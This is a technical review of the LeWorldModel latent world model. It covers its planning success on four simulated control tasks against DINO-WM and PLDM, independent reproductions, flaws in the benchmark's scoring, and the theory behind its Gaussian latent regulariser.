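With β = 1, an action with an advantage of 1 counts about 7.4 times as much as one with an advantage of −1.

*LeWorldModel* shows the scores of these three policies only in a bar chart, and its text compares LeWM with just PLDM and DINO-WM. But policies are strong baselines in this test, because the goals come from the kind of behaviour they imitate. For example, An and colleagues' prediction-free policy reached 84% on Push-T, more than PLDM or the image-only DINO-WM achieved in the LeWM team's tests.

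### Success rates

Oberweger and colleagues transcribed LeWM's rates from the paper's chart, and Zhao, Nie and colleagues (2026), in *Sub-JEPA*, did the same for the other methods. The last row comes from Oberweger and colleagues' own tests.

| Method | Two-Room (%) | Reacher (%) | Push-T (%) | OGBench-Cube (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeWM | 87 | 86 | 96 | 74 |
| DINO-WM, images only | 100 | 79 | 74 | 86 |
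| DINO-WM with proprioception | 100 | not reported | 92 | not reported |
| PLDM | 97 | 78 | 78 | 65 |
| Random actions | 25 (goals 25 steps away) | 11 | 2 | 46 |

Some of the gaps between LeWM and the image-only DINO-WM are small for a test with 50 episodes. If every episode were an independent trial, LeWM's 7-point lead on Reacher would have a standard error of about 7.6 points, so it could easily be chance. DINO-WM's 12-point lead on OGBench-Cube is about 1.5 standard errors. The gaps on Push-T and Two-Room are each about three standard errors, so they are unlikely to be chance. Oberweger and colleagues found the same order on all four tasks with 500 episodes each, so even the Reacher lead is probably real.

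### Why DINO-WM has two scores on Push-T

The chart in *LeWorldModel* gives DINO-WM 74% on Push-T, but the table of repeated training runs gives it 92%. The difference is whether DINO-WM receives proprioception as an extra input. Zhao and colleagues report 74% without it and 92% with it. *LeWorldModel* says it leaves proprioception out unless otherwise specified, but the table with the 92% doesn't mention proprioception.

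When both models use only images, LeWM leads DINO-WM by 22 points. When DINO-WM also receives the dot's position, the lead shrinks to 4 points, which is within the variation between training runs. The position is useful on Push-T because the dot's final position is part of the success condition.

The 22-point gap is the relevant one for judging how much a model can learn from pixels. But a real robot arm usually has sensors that measure its joint angles, so the 4-point gap would matter more to someone choosing a system for a robot. The team tested LeWM only on images, so the results don't show how much it would gain from the same measurements.

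Results from DINO-WM's original paper are not directly comparable with either number. In its documentation for the evaluation platform, Galilai Group lists about 86% for DINO-WM on Push-T with a limit of 50 actions and notes that the original tests had no such limit.

### Where LeWM wins and loses

LeWM's clearest win is on Push-T, the task that requires controlling an object through contact. The team takes this as a sign that LeWM captures the quantities that matter for the task, since it wins even when DINO-WM is given the dot's position. Push-T does seem to require something the other tasks don't. A later model, introduced in *FIRM-WM* (2026), beat a matched LeWM checkpoint on the other three tasks but reached only 75.7% on Push-T, against 90.0% for LeWM.

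LeWM may have had an advantage over DINO-WM on Push-T. The LeWM team ran its ablations on that task and may have used it to choose dropout and predictor size, while DINO-WM kept the settings from its original paper. On the other three tasks, LeWM averages 82%, the image-only DINO-WM 88% and PLDM 80%.

**Reacher.** LeWM leads both rivals by 7 or 8 points, and the team offers no specific explanation. One possibility is that an encoder trained only on images of this arm can use its whole embedding for the arm's configuration, whereas DINOv2 produces general-purpose features. By the same reasoning, LeWM should also win in Two-Room, but it comes last of the three there.

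DINO-WM does better than LeWorldModel on OGBench-Cube. The LeWorldModel team suggests this is because the scene is three-dimensional and visually more complex, which makes it harder to train an encoder from scratch. Their project page adds that DINOv2's large-scale pretraining probably gives DINO-WM richer visual knowledge.

Pretraining may help, but it isn't necessary for a good score. Like LeWM, Delta-JEPA learns its encoder from scratch, but it prevents collapse with a form of inverse dynamics instead of SIGReg. In Oberweger and colleagues' tests, it succeeded in 80.2% of episodes on OGBench-Cube, compared with 78.6% for DINO-WM and 69.8% for LeWM. LeWM's lower score may therefore be due more to what its loss trains the encoder to record than to how much data the encoder was trained on.

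*LeWorldModel* describes DINO-WM's lead on the cube task as slight, but the scoring makes it look smaller than it is. *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) found that an agent that does nothing succeeds 56% of the time. In many 25-step stretches of the recordings, the cube hardly moves, perhaps because the arm is still approaching it or has already put it down, so the cube starts within 4 centimetres of its target.

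To correct for this, the paper rescales a success rate s using the do-nothing rate f:

100 · (s − f)/(100 − f)

The formula gives the percentage of the remaining tests that a planner solves. With f = 56, the published rates become 68% for DINO-WM, 41% for LeWM and 20% for PLDM. These figures are approximate because the do-nothing rate comes from a different sample of episodes, but DINO-WM's lead on the tests that require moving the cube is probably more than twice the published 12 points.

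*LeWAM* also describes an example in which the gripper never reaches its position in the goal image, but the test counts a success because it scores only the cube, which has stayed near its target. The paper therefore adds a stricter version of the task that also checks the gripper. LeWM's planning objective compares embeddings of the whole scene, so the planner may partly optimize for an arm position that doesn't affect the original score.

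On Two-Room, LeWM finishes 13 points behind DINO-WM and 10 behind PLDM. The team tentatively suggests that the scene varies in too few ways to suit SIGReg's 192-dimensional Gaussian target, which may leave the latent space poorly structured.

A linear probe recovers the dot's position equally well from LeWM's and PLDM's embeddings, with a correlation of 0.996 for both. In the appendix, the team concludes that the planning gap must come from something else, such as the predictor or the planning procedure. This is compatible with the SIGReg explanation, because an embedding can contain the position and still arrange positions in a way that leads to bad plans. Two-Room would expose such a flaw more than the other tasks. Each plan covers only 25 of the 100 steps, so the planner has to rely on distances in latent space to move the dot toward the door long before the goal is within reach.

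### What "competitive" covers

The abstract of *LeWorldModel* calls LeWM competitive "across diverse 2D and 3D control tasks". That is fair when the comparison is with the image-only DINO-WM, especially given how much less computation LeWM needs. LeWM does better on two tasks and worse on two, and the averages are nearly equal. When DINO-WM also uses proprioception on the tasks where the team tested that option, its average rises to 89%, three points above LeWM's.

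The paper's introduction also says that LeWM surpasses existing end-to-end JEPAs. LeWM beats PLDM on three of the four tasks but loses to it in Two-Room. The project page makes the narrower claim that LeWM beats PLDM on all the "challenging" tasks.

"Diverse" is harder to justify, since only one of the four tasks is in 3D. The introduction lists locomotion among the kinds of task tested, but none of the four requires an agent to walk or run.

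### What the test leaves out

The start and goal come from the same recording, so every goal is reachable and a recorded agent has already reached it. Oberweger and colleagues, who follow the same procedure, describe the goals as states from the training dataset, so a model may have trained on the frames between the start and the goal. LeWM doesn't imitate the actions in those frames, but it would have been trained to predict their results. A goal photo of a block arranged by hand could easily be unlike any scene in the recordings.

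The goals are also close, and the number of recorded steps to a goal is a poor measure of how hard it is to reach. An agent may wander for 100 steps and end up near where it started, or carry a cube across the table in 25. On OGBench-Cube, doing nothing succeeds in 45% of tests even when the goal is 100 steps away. *Beyond a single latent space* (2026) found that several methods' success rates on this task don't fall steadily as the goal moves further along the recording.

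*Latent Projection for Latent Planning* (2026) describes a similar problem in a maze where the recorded actions were random. The moving object often got stuck in a corner, so many starts and goals were close together, which inflated the success rate. The Push-T scores are less likely to be inflated this way, since random actions succeed in only 2% of tests.

All four tasks are simulations, and the start and goal images have the same camera angle and lighting. On a real table, a shadow or a slightly moved camera could change the embedding even if the block stayed still, and the planner would treat that change as distance from the goal.

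## Do the results hold up when others repeat them?

Other researchers have confirmed that LeWM trains without collapsing, plans quickly and reaches most nearby goals. Their success rates are usually lower than the published ones, by about 5 to 10 percentage points when averaged over the four tasks. The most detailed check covers only Two-Room. In August 2026, Singh, an independent researcher, published a version of the Two-Room model rebuilt from the paper and the released code, without running the official training script.

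### Rebuilding the Two-Room model

Singh rented a GPU for four training runs, at about six dollars each, and ran all the tests on a laptop. Each run took a few hours, which matches the training time Maes and colleagues report. Singh's final model reached 47 of 50 goals (94%). The released model reached 42 of the same 50 (84%), close to the published 87%. A linear probe recovered the dot's position as well as in the original, with a correlation of 0.999 against 0.996.

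The gap between 94% and 84% may be luck. The rebuilt model succeeded in five episodes where the released model failed, and the reverse never happened. If the two models were equally good, the probability that all five episodes would favour the same model would be 2 × (1/2)⁵, or about 6%. Singh also trained each version only once, so another random seed might give a different result.

The first three models had seemed to plan worse than an agent that moves at random. To save time, Singh had tested them in a simplified copy of Two-Room with images of 32 by 32 pixels. The copy looked almost the same as the original, but its door was narrower and higher and its border had small marks in the corners. The embeddings of its images were typically 61 units from the nearest embedding of a training image, whereas those of neighbouring training images were 2.4 units apart. The planner was therefore working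 far outside the model's training data. A probe did not reveal the problem because Singh ran it on images from the original.

### Four details missing from the configuration files

The rebuilt model worked only after Singh compared 40 elements of it with the official source code and corrected four details. Singh says none of the four appears in any released configuration (settings) file.

- The predictor needs all five actions in a block, not the single one that Singh's first version supplied. In Two-Room, the dot's movement over a block is proportional to the sum of the actions, and the movement implied by one action was wrong by a median of 25.6 units, about twice the 13.3 units that the dot typically moves.
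- The action input therefore has to be ten numbers wide. The training script calculates this width when it starts.
- The code normalises each colour channel with the mean and standard deviation of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. Singh had only scaled the pixel values to between 0 and 1. With ImageNet normalisation, the released model's prediction error is 0.41 times that of a baseline which assumes that nothing moves. Without it, the error is 5.1 times the baseline's.
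- The code also standardises the actions, using their mean and standard deviation in the dataset. Before calculating these, it has to drop an invalid value at the end of each of the 10,000 recordings, which would otherwise spoil the statistics.

With all four corrections, the prediction loss on held-out clips fell from 0.306 to 0.0086. Singh made the corrections together, so the experiment doesn't show how much each contributed, though the missing actions probably mattered most.

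The claim that no configuration file contains these details is slightly too strong. The file released with the model lists an action width of ten, which could alert a careful reader to the missing actions. Anyone who runs the official training script also gets all four details automatically. The omission makes the method harder to rebuild but is no reason to doubt the published results. Singh also describes it as a gap in the documentation.

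### Where the paper and the released files disagree

| Setting for Two-Room | Paper | Released files |
|---|---|---|
| Training epochs | 10 | 100 |
| SIGReg weight λ | 0.1 | 0.09 |
| Parameters | about 15 million | 18.03 million |
| Past embeddings the predictor receives | 1 | 3 |
| Rounds of CEM per plan | 10 | 30 |
| Goal offset and actions allowed | 100 and 150, or 25 and 50, depending on the version | 25 and 50 |

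Several of these conflicts are harmless. The two values of λ are nearly equal, and the lower parameter count leaves out the projection networks. The released model reached 42 of 50 goals with either number of CEM rounds.

The number of epochs matters more, because 100 epochs would take ten times as long as the few hours the paper reports. Singh's final model trained for ten epochs and did at least as well as the released one, so ten seem to be enough for Two-Room. It is still unclear which learning-rate schedule produced the released model. Singh wrote to the paper's corresponding author on 31 July to ask about this and three other points, but had received no answer when submitting the reproduction.

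### Does the released model score 84% or 14%?

The goal offset affects the result far more than any other setting in the table. Singh tested three models on goals at two distances. The first column of numbers gives each model's prediction error relative to the error from assuming that nothing moves, so lower is better.

| Model | Relative prediction error | 25 steps away, 50 actions | 100 steps away, 50 actions | 100 steps away, 150 actions |
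|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singh's earlier model, without the four corrections | 0.829 | 78% | 54% | 80% |
| Released model | 0.410 | 84% | 12% | 14% |
| Singh's final model | 0.116 | 94% | 20% | 26% |
| Random actions | none | 18% | 0% | 2% |

Singh says the longer setting, with 100 steps and 150 actions, comes from Appendix F.1 of the LeWM paper. If so, the paper describes a test in which its released model scores 14% instead of 87%.

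However, the appendix exists in more than one version, and a copy saved in June 2026 gives the same values as the released code (25 steps and 50 actions). Singh must have read a version with the longer setting, but cites the paper without a version number. The June copy has a separate sentence for Two-Room even though its values match those for Reacher and OGBench-Cube. It looks like this sentence was corrected, in which case Singh used an older version.

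Other tests also suggest that the published 87% came from the shorter setting. With goals 25 steps away, Oberweger and colleagues measured 85.6% for the released model, and An and colleagues measured 90%. *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models* reports 84.0% for LeWM at 25 steps and 13.3% at 100, compared with 93.3% and 52.0% for PLDM. PLDM's published score is 97%, so both models' published scores are closer to their 25-step results.

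Some doubt remains because Singh's earlier model, which received one past embedding as the paper describes, reached 80% of the distant goals when it had 150 actions. A model like that could have produced the published 87% under the longer setting, although the released one could not. The 100 steps may also have been a maximum distance rather than an exact one. The testing platform's documentation describes the offset that way, but Singh did not test this reading.

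If the shorter setting is correct, a single plan of 25 actions covers the whole recorded route to the goal. LeWM's low score in Two-Room would then not be caused by planning towards a goal beyond the end of its rollout.

### Better predictions, worse plans

The models with more accurate predictions planned better at 25 steps, but at 100 steps the least accurate model did best by a wide margin. With 50 actions, the released model finished an average of 122.5 units from the distant goals, slightly farther than the 111.1 units for an agent moving at random.

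Singh attributes LeWM's low scores at 100 steps to the dataset, which does make the test odd. Only 6,056 of the 10,000 recordings are long enough to supply a goal 100 steps away, and those are the ones in which the recorded agent ran out of time. It had reached its own target in only 91 of them, so the goal is wherever a mostly unsuccessful agent happened to be at the end. But the dataset can't explain why LeWM fails, because such goals are still reachable. In a separate test, a simple program that knew the true positions and steered through the door reached all 220 of the goals Singh gave it, which were also 100 steps away.

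The comparison also doesn't show that accurate predictions harm planning. Singh points out that the least accurate model received one past embedding, while the other two received three. That model was also trained with half the usual λ and a lower learning rate, so any of these differences could explain the result.

Another of Singh's experiments shows how risky it is to draw conclusions from a single trained model. Singh tested whether LeWM has particular trouble with goals on the other side of the wall, and committed to the design and the list of episodes beforehand. The earlier model reached 79.1% of goals in the same room and 40.0% of equally distant goals in the other room. A gap that large would arise by chance about 3 times in 100 million. After Singh corrected the scale of the planned actions, the gap shrank from 39 points to 13. The final model reached 14.5% of goals in the same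 room and 20.9% in the other room, a difference small enough to be chance. The first gap, though real for the earlier model with the original action scale, was therefore not a general property of LeWM.

### Reruns on the other tasks

Singh's work covers one task, but several teams have tested LeWM on all four, usually to compare it with their own methods. *Latent Energy Action Planning with World Models* (Pham and Bera, 2026) uses LeWM's standard search as the baseline for a new planner.

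| Test of LeWM | Model | Episodes per task | Two-Room (%) | Reacher (%) | Push-T (%) | OGBench-Cube (%) | Average (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maes and colleagues (published) | original | 50 | 87 | 86 | 96 | 74 | 85.8 |
| Oberweger and colleagues | released | 10 sets of 50 | 85.6 | 82.0 | 86.4 | 69.8 | 81.0 |
| Pham and Bera | released | 100 | 85 | 75 | 88 | 62 | 77.5 |
| *Delta-JEPA* | retrained | 3 sets of 500 | 74.9 | 79.9 | 84.5 | 64.1 | 75.9 |
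| An and colleagues | released | 50 | 90 | not tested | 94 | 72 | none |

All twelve scores from the three complete reruns are below the published ones. An and colleagues came much closer to the published scores and exceeded the one for Two-Room.

Sample size explains some of the differences. If a model's true success rate is p, the standard error of a test with n independent episodes is:

√(p(1 − p)/n)

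For a true success rate of 86%, the standard error is 4.9 points with 50 episodes and 1.6 points with 500. The published scores for Two-Room, Reacher and OGBench-Cube are all within one standard error of those from Oberweger and colleagues, so chance variation in a sample of 50 episodes could explain the differences.

Luck is a less likely explanation for the Push-T result. A model with a true success rate of 86.4% would reach at least 48 of 50 goals only about 3% of the time. Across four tasks, though, the chance of at least one score this lucky is about 10%. The result could therefore be due to luck, but it could also come from choosing settings that happened to suit the test episodes.

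The tests also differ in their details. Oberweger and colleagues used 30 rounds of CEM on every task, while the original used 10 outside Push-T, but more search should not lower the scores much. They describe their planner as repeating each planned action for five steps, whereas the original search can choose five different actions. If their planner worked that way, it had less precise control over the dot, which would matter most when pushing a block. Pham and Bera limited how large an action could be, which may have held LeWM back if the limit also applied to the baseline. The *Delta-JEPA* scores come from a newly trained model, so differences in training could also affect them.

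Testing LeWM and DINO-WM under the same conditions gives a fairer comparison. When Oberweger and colleagues retrained the image-only DINO-WM, it scored 99.8% on Two-Room, 77.0% on Reacher, 76.0% on Push-T and 78.6% on OGBench-Cube. LeWM led by 10 points on Push-T, less than half the published 22, and DINO-WM's average of 82.9% was about two points above LeWM's. The claim that LeWM is competitive with DINO-WM therefore holds up better than LeWM's individual scores.

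The speed claim also holds. On an RTX 4090, LeWM took 0.48 seconds to make one plan, while DINO-WM took 61.6 seconds. LeWM was therefore 128 times as fast, compared with the published 48 times.

### The same method with point clouds

Oberweger and colleagues tested LeWM mainly to see whether its method also works without a camera. In the four tasks, they simulated a laser scanner that sends out 10,000 rays and records where each one first hits a surface. They replayed the original recordings through the scanner, so the new dataset contained the same actions and movements. They then swapped the encoder's image-reading part for one that reads points, and trained the model with LeWM's predictor and two-term loss.

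The new model, Point-LeWM, succeeded in 87.0% of tests in Two-Room, 80.4% on Reacher, 83.6% on Push-T and 66.0% on OGBench-Cube. None of these scores differs significantly from the image model's. This is a stronger test of the training method than rerunning a released model, because another team trained a model from scratch on a different kind of input. There was also a risk that the model would encode only the unchanging background, since only about 0.3% of the points in Two-Room fall on the moving agent.

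The planner doesn't need a scan of the goal either. The team trained a small network to turn target coordinates, such as the position and angle of the block, into a goal embedding. Planning towards that embedding worked about as well as planning towards a recorded scan.

Noise was a bigger problem. When the team added small random errors to the measured distances, success on Push-T fell below 5%, because the noise hid the thin block against the table. The team also trained Point-LeWM on depth-camera recordings of a real robot arm, but did not use it to control the arm. A nonlinear probe located the gripper to within 5.5 centimetres on average, but its estimates of the gripper's orientation were off by 19 degrees. A version that used action reconstruction instead of SIGReg reduced these errors to 2.1 centimetres and 7.9 degrees.

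### How many cube tests require moving the cube?

*Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models* reports that an idle agent succeeds 56% of the time on OGBench-Cube, on the same benchmark platform and with the same goal offset as LeWM's published 74%. The idle rate depends on how many of the chosen episodes start with the cube near its target, and hardly at all on the number of actions allowed, because waiting longer doesn't move the cube.

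A random agent tested by Oberweger and colleagues gives a second estimate of the idle agent's success rate. The random agent succeeded in 46.0% of 500 tests with the original goal offset and action limit. Only the cube's position counts, so a random agent should pass nearly every test that an idle agent passes. The idle agent's success rate in those episodes therefore can't be much above 46%. The random agent's score varied by 8.5 points between sets of 50 episodes, so the choice of episodes may explain much of the difference from 56%.

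For each estimate, the table leaves out the tests an idle agent would pass and gives the share of the remaining tests that LeWM passed.

| Test of LeWM on OGBench-Cube | Reported success (%) | Share of remaining tests if the idle rate is 46% | Share of remaining tests if the idle rate is 56% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published | 74 | 52% | 41% |
| Oberweger and colleagues | 69.8 | 44% | 31% |
| *Delta-JEPA* retraining | 64.1 | 34% | 18% |
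| Pham and Bera | 62 | 30% | 14% |

So LeWM solves between about one in seven and roughly half of the tests that require moving the cube, depending on which figures are used. The adjustment also increases the uncertainty. With an idle rate of 56%, one episode in a set of 50 changes the adjusted score by 4.5 points instead of 2.

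## Is a Gaussian the right shape for the latent space?

An encoder has to spread its embeddings out to avoid collapse, but they don't have to follow a Gaussian distribution. Points spread over a cube or the surface of a sphere would also keep different images apart. SIGReg's Gaussian target comes from Balestriero and LeCun, who argue that it is the best choice when nobody knows how the embeddings will be used later.

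### The argument from unknown tasks

Suppose someone fits a probe to a trained encoder's embeddings to predict a new quantity, such as the type of object in a photo. Balestriero and LeCun compared embedding distributions with the same total variance to find the one that keeps the probe's error low whatever that quantity is.

For an ordinary linear probe, the uncertainty in the fitted coefficients is proportional to the sum of 1/v, where v is the variance of the embeddings along each main direction. For a fixed total variance, this sum is smallest when the variances are equal. For example, two directions with a variance of 1 each give a sum of 2, while variances of 1.9 and 0.1 give 10.5. For probes that also penalise large coefficients, Balestriero and LeCun proved that any embedding with unequal variances has a larger bias than the equal-variance version on at least one task.

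Equal variances don't single out the Gaussian, because a uniform distribution over a cube has them too. The argument for the Gaussian relies on probes that average the known answers of nearby embeddings. Where the density of embeddings changes quickly, most neighbours lie on the denser side and bias the average towards their answers. For a fixed total variance, the isotropic Gaussian is the only distribution that minimises this bias. The proof covers the main term of the error for nearest-neighbour probes with small neighbourhoods, and an upper bound on the error for kernel probes, which give closer neighbours more weight.

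These results concern the worst case over unknown tasks. On a known task, unequal variances can be better, because a penalised linear probe has less bias when the quantity it predicts lies along a high-variance direction. LeWM's main task is known, since its planner always measures the squared distance to a goal. Unlike a probe, the planner can't amplify a low-variance direction, because it gives all 192 numbers the same weight.

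### A theorem about hidden variables

Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (June 2026) reported that preprints from LeCun's circle "prove the JEPA target". The theorem in *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?* (Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero, 2026) is narrower than that claim.

It describes a world with N independent hidden variables z, such as positions, which an unknown process turns into images. Each variable follows a standard Gaussian distribution and changes from one image to the next according to:

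z′ = ρz + √(1 − ρ²) η

Here η is fresh Gaussian noise, and ρ, between 0 and 1, is the correlation between successive values. Training looks for the encoder that puts successive images closest together while its embeddings follow an N-dimensional standard Gaussian. If h(z) is the embedding of a scene with hidden variables z, the theorem gives:

average of ‖h(z′) − h(z)‖² ≥ 2(1 − ρ)N, with equality only if h(z) = Qz

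Q is a rotation, possibly combined with a reflection, so the best encoder recovers the hidden variables exactly, apart from the direction of the axes.

Curved functions of z are harder to predict than linear ones. With ρ = 0.9, successive values of a hidden variable have a correlation of 0.9, but the correlation is only 0.81 for a purely quadratic function and 0.73 for a purely cubic one. Each number in the embedding has a fixed variance of 1, so any variance that goes into curved functions makes successive embeddings less alike.

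Rotation doesn't change distances, so a planner that minimises the distance to a goal would choose the same actions as one that knew the true variables. Klindt and colleagues checked their proofs with the proof checker Lean, taking some standard results as given.

They also proved that, among worlds with independent variables, a stable distribution and additive noise, only those with Gaussian hidden variables guarantee that every optimal encoder is linear. This result is about the hidden variables, not the target distribution for the embeddings. In a Gaussian world, the embeddings only need equal variances and no correlations, which VICReg's penalties also encourage. In simulations with up to 2,048 hidden variables, SIGReg and VICReg both recovered them almost perfectly. The theorem therefore gives no reason to prefer SIGReg in a Gaussian world, although SIGReg did better in experiments where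 the hidden variables had more extreme values than a Gaussian would produce.

LeWM doesn't meet the theorem's conditions. The theorem doesn't include actions, and it requires the embedding to have exactly as many numbers as the world has hidden variables. It also requires those variables to be Gaussian. Klindt and colleagues tested the Gaussian condition on Reacher, whose hidden variables are its two joint angles. When they generated the angles with the Gaussian process above, a linear function of the angles explained up to 95% of the variance in the embeddings. With the 10,000 recordings from the LeWM project, a linear function never explained more than half of the variance.

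Joint angles also wrap around, so the configurations of a two-joint arm form the surface of a doughnut instead of a flat plane. *Beyond Gaussian Worlds* (Nicollier, Meinhardt-Llopis et al., 2026) extends the theory to such curved spaces. It proves that if the hidden variables are spread evenly over a sphere, a spherical target recovers them up to rotation or reflection. In the paper's experiments, targets with the wrong geometry distorted the hidden variables. Whether a Gaussian is a good target therefore depends on the geometry of the world's hidden variables.

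### Two degrees of freedom in 192 dimensions

The dot's position in Two-Room has only two degrees of freedom, so we can picture the possible positions as points on a sheet of paper. The encoder places this sheet in the latent space. It can bend and stretch the sheet but not tear it, because a small movement of the dot should change the embedding only slightly.

In three dimensions, SIGReg's target is a round cloud. A flat sheet of paper has no thickness, so its projection onto the direction perpendicular to it is zero everywhere, and SIGReg penalises that. Crumpling the sheet into a ball spreads it out in every direction and lowers the penalty, though the sheet still can't fill the ball completely. Points from opposite corners of the sheet may now touch, so the straight-line distance between two points in the ball is a poor guide to their distance along the sheet.

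With 192 dimensions, the encoder needs 192 uncorrelated numbers that all depend on the same two coordinates. It could build them from wave patterns across a square room:

cos(πkx) · cos(πly), with k and l from 0 to 13

x and y run from 0 to 1 across the room. Excluding the constant pattern, there are 195 patterns, enough for all 192 numbers. The finest go from peak to trough within a thirteenth of the room's width. In an embedding built this way, two positions a quarter of the room apart would be roughly as distant as two at opposite ends. The planner could detect when the dot was almost at the goal, but from further away it would have little indication of which way to go.

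A trained LeWM doesn't go this far, because its prediction loss favours patterns that change slowly and a batch of 128 images is too small for SIGReg to check every dimension. The best rebuilt Two-Room model still used about 68 dimensions by Singh's estimate, far more than two. Ivashkov and colleagues likewise found that SIGReg spread the variance over many directions in each task, with no clear cutoff beyond which the rest were negligible.

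### Does this explain the weak Two-Room score?

*LeWorldModel* suggests this mismatch as a possible cause, and the equally good results from probing LeWM and PLDM for position don't rule it out. In *Representation Geometry Matters for Planning with JEPA World Models*, Hu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) proved that a linear probe can recover a quantity perfectly even if that quantity has almost no effect on latent distances. For example, if two of 192 independent Gaussian numbers contained the position, they would contribute about 1% of the average squared distance between embeddings. By the formula in the proof, the correlation between squared latent distance and squared distance in the room would be only 0.10.

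In Two-Room the other numbers also depend on the position, so the real correlation should be higher. Hu and colleagues measured a rank correlation of 0.41 for LeWM and 0.85 for DINO-WM. LeWM's distances are a worse guide to position than DINO-WM's, even though the position is easy to read from LeWM's embeddings.

Singh's rebuilt model reached 94% of nearby goals, so a 192-dimensional Gaussian target doesn't always lead to a low score. In a test of 50 episodes, PLDM's published 97% is only one or two episodes better. But the 94% comes from a single model, and other tests suggest that it did unusually well. LeWM averaged 84.3% over six random seeds in tests by Zhao and colleagues, and 88.2% over three in tests by Achituve and colleagues. The weakness appears to be real, though its size varies with the training and with the episodes used for testing.

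Achituve and colleagues also tested the suggestion more directly by changing the length of LeWM's embedding. In Two-Room, success fell from 95.0% with 32 numbers to 92.2% with 96 and 88.2% with 192. With a larger encoder, it fell from 96.5% with 32 numbers to 83.2% with 384. On Push-T, however, LeWM did better with 192 numbers than with 96. These results fit the idea that extra dimensions hurt in simple scenes, but they don't prove that the Gaussian target is responsible. A longer embedding also gives the predictor more to predict, which Achituve and colleagues suggest may make its errors worse.

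### Relaxing the target

Zhao and colleagues kept all 192 numbers and changed only the regulariser. Their Sub-JEPA projects each embedding into several small subspaces, chosen at random before training and then fixed. For Two-Room, it uses 32 subspaces of six dimensions each. SIGReg tests each subspace separately, so the embeddings must look Gaussian within each one, but the subspaces may contain overlapping information. An encoder can therefore satisfy the test with far fewer than 192 independent numbers.

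Success in Two-Room rose from 84.3% to 95.0%. It was 87.0% with a single subspace covering all 192 dimensions, so most of the gain came from dividing the space. The number of dimensions in use fell most in Two-Room and OGBench-Cube, the two tasks where success rose most. These results support the LeWM team's suggestion more strongly than the tests of embedding length do, because the predictor still had to predict 192 numbers.

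Achituve and colleagues' model, ALeWM, can use a different number of dimensions in each episode. A small network chooses k, and the predictor receives only the first k dimensions of each embedding, with the rest set to zero. The predictor must still predict the full next embedding, which encourages the encoder to put the most useful information first.

Ordinary SIGReg would penalise all those zeros, so ALeWM uses a variant called MixSIGReg. Its target is a mixture of Gaussians of different widths. With probability π(k), the first k numbers follow a standard Gaussian and the others are zero. Along a direction u, the target characteristic function changes from e^(−t²/2) to:

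φ(t) = Σₖ π(k) · exp(−t²‖u₁:ₖ‖²/2)

Here u₁:ₖ is the first k numbers of u. If k were 8 half the time and 192 the other half, the first 8 numbers would have a variance of 1 and the rest a variance of 0.5. The target therefore still requires all the numbers to vary, but the later ones can vary less.

At test time, the network chooses k from the start and goal images, and the planner measures distance using only the first k numbers. The table shows success rates in percent. The two teams used different test episodes, so each method is best compared with the LeWM results from the same team.

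| Task | LeWM, Zhao and colleagues | Sub-JEPA | LeWM with 192 numbers, Achituve and colleagues | LeWM with best length up to 192 | ALeWM | Average k in ALeWM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-Room | 84.3 | 95.0 | 88.2 | 95.0 | 100.0 | 8 |
| Reacher | 82.7 | 84.0 | 83.7 | 84.5 | 85.8 | 49 |
| Push-T | 84.7 | 89.0 | 92.7 | 92.7 | 96.0 | 53 |
| OGBench-Cube | 67.3 | 76.3 | 68.7 | 72.3 | 79.0 | 16 |

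MixSIGReg accounts for part of ALeWM's gain. When Achituve and colleagues replaced it with ordinary SIGReg, success fell by 2.5 points on Push-T and 8.2 points on OGBench-Cube, and the planner used many more numbers. Both ALeWM and Sub-JEPA still use Gaussian targets, so their results are evidence against forcing all 192 dimensions to vary equally and independently, not against using a Gaussian.

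The effect of extra embedding dimensions on the recovery of hidden variables is less clear. Achituve and colleagues trained LeWM on a simulated pair of oscillators with four hidden variables. A linear probe scored 0.98 out of 1 when the embedding had four dimensions, 0.93 with six and 0.90 with eight. Klindt and colleagues found no such decline in a different simulation with eight hidden variables, where recovery levelled off once the embedding had enough dimensions.

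Other researchers relax the target in different ways. *Anisotropic Representations Improve Planning in JEPA World Models* (2026) keeps a single Gaussian but lets training choose a different variance for each number in the embedding, with the total variance fixed. Das and Chaudhari argue that LeJEPA's two loss terms conflict, because an embedding's length and direction are independent in an isotropic Gaussian, but the term that pulls related images together makes them dependent. Their alternative, PolarReg, constrains length and direction separately and matched LeJEPA's accuracy on ImageNet in 4.7 times fewer epochs. That result is for image recognition and may not carry over to planning.

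### Training the distances directly

*Decision-Metric Alignment in Latent World Models* (2026) explains that even a perfect Gaussian wouldn't guarantee useful distances, because SIGReg doesn't limit how much the encoder stretches or squeezes a small region.

Hu and colleagues addressed this with SCALE, which adds a third term to LeWM's loss. The term compares pairs of images and rewards a high correlation between the squared distance separating their embeddings and the squared distance separating their true states, such as the dot's positions. For comparison, they trained a version called Aux, which uses the same true states but only has to make them readable from the embedding.

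They tested each method with CEM and with iCEM, a more sample-efficient variant, at five computing budgets. Each result combines two training runs, each tested on 600 episodes. The table gives iCEM success rates averaged over the budgets, along with the rank correlation between latent and true distances. PointMaze is an additional navigation task.

| Task | LeWM (%) | Aux (%) | SCALE (%) | DINO-WM (%) | Distance correlation, LeWM | Distance correlation, DINO-WM |
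|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-Room | 82.5 | 83.3 | 92.7 | 98.2 | 0.41 | 0.85 |
| PointMaze | 80.9 | 78.7 | 83.4 | 90.4 | 0.52 | 0.50 |
| Reacher | 78.8 | 80.0 | 81.4 | 73.3 | 0.18 | 0.46 |
| Push-T | 63.9 | 69.1 | 68.3 | 51.7 | 0.13 | 0.70 |
| OGBench-Cube | 64.3 | 68.4 | 70.8 | 62.5 | 0.00 | 0.46 |

In Two-Room, making the position easier to read hardly helped, while training the distances raised success by 10 points, or 11.7 with CEM. This is the best evidence that LeWM's problem there is how its latent space is arranged and not a lack of information. But SCALE's predictions were also about 21% more accurate relative to the spread of its embeddings, so part of the gain may come from better rollouts.

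SCALE keeps SIGReg in its loss, so the Gaussian penalty doesn't prevent useful distances. But on most tasks SCALE concentrated more of the variance in a few directions than LeWM did, so its embeddings moved away from the isotropic target. Unlike LeWM, SCALE also needs the simulator's true state during training.

The Push-T results show that distance correlation isn't enough to predict success. DINO-WM had a much higher correlation than LeWM but reached fewer goals. Its relative prediction error was eight times as large, and a good distance measure helps little if the predicted end states are wrong. The correlation also covers random pairs of images, whereas planning mostly requires ranking outcomes near one goal.

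### Room for straight trajectories

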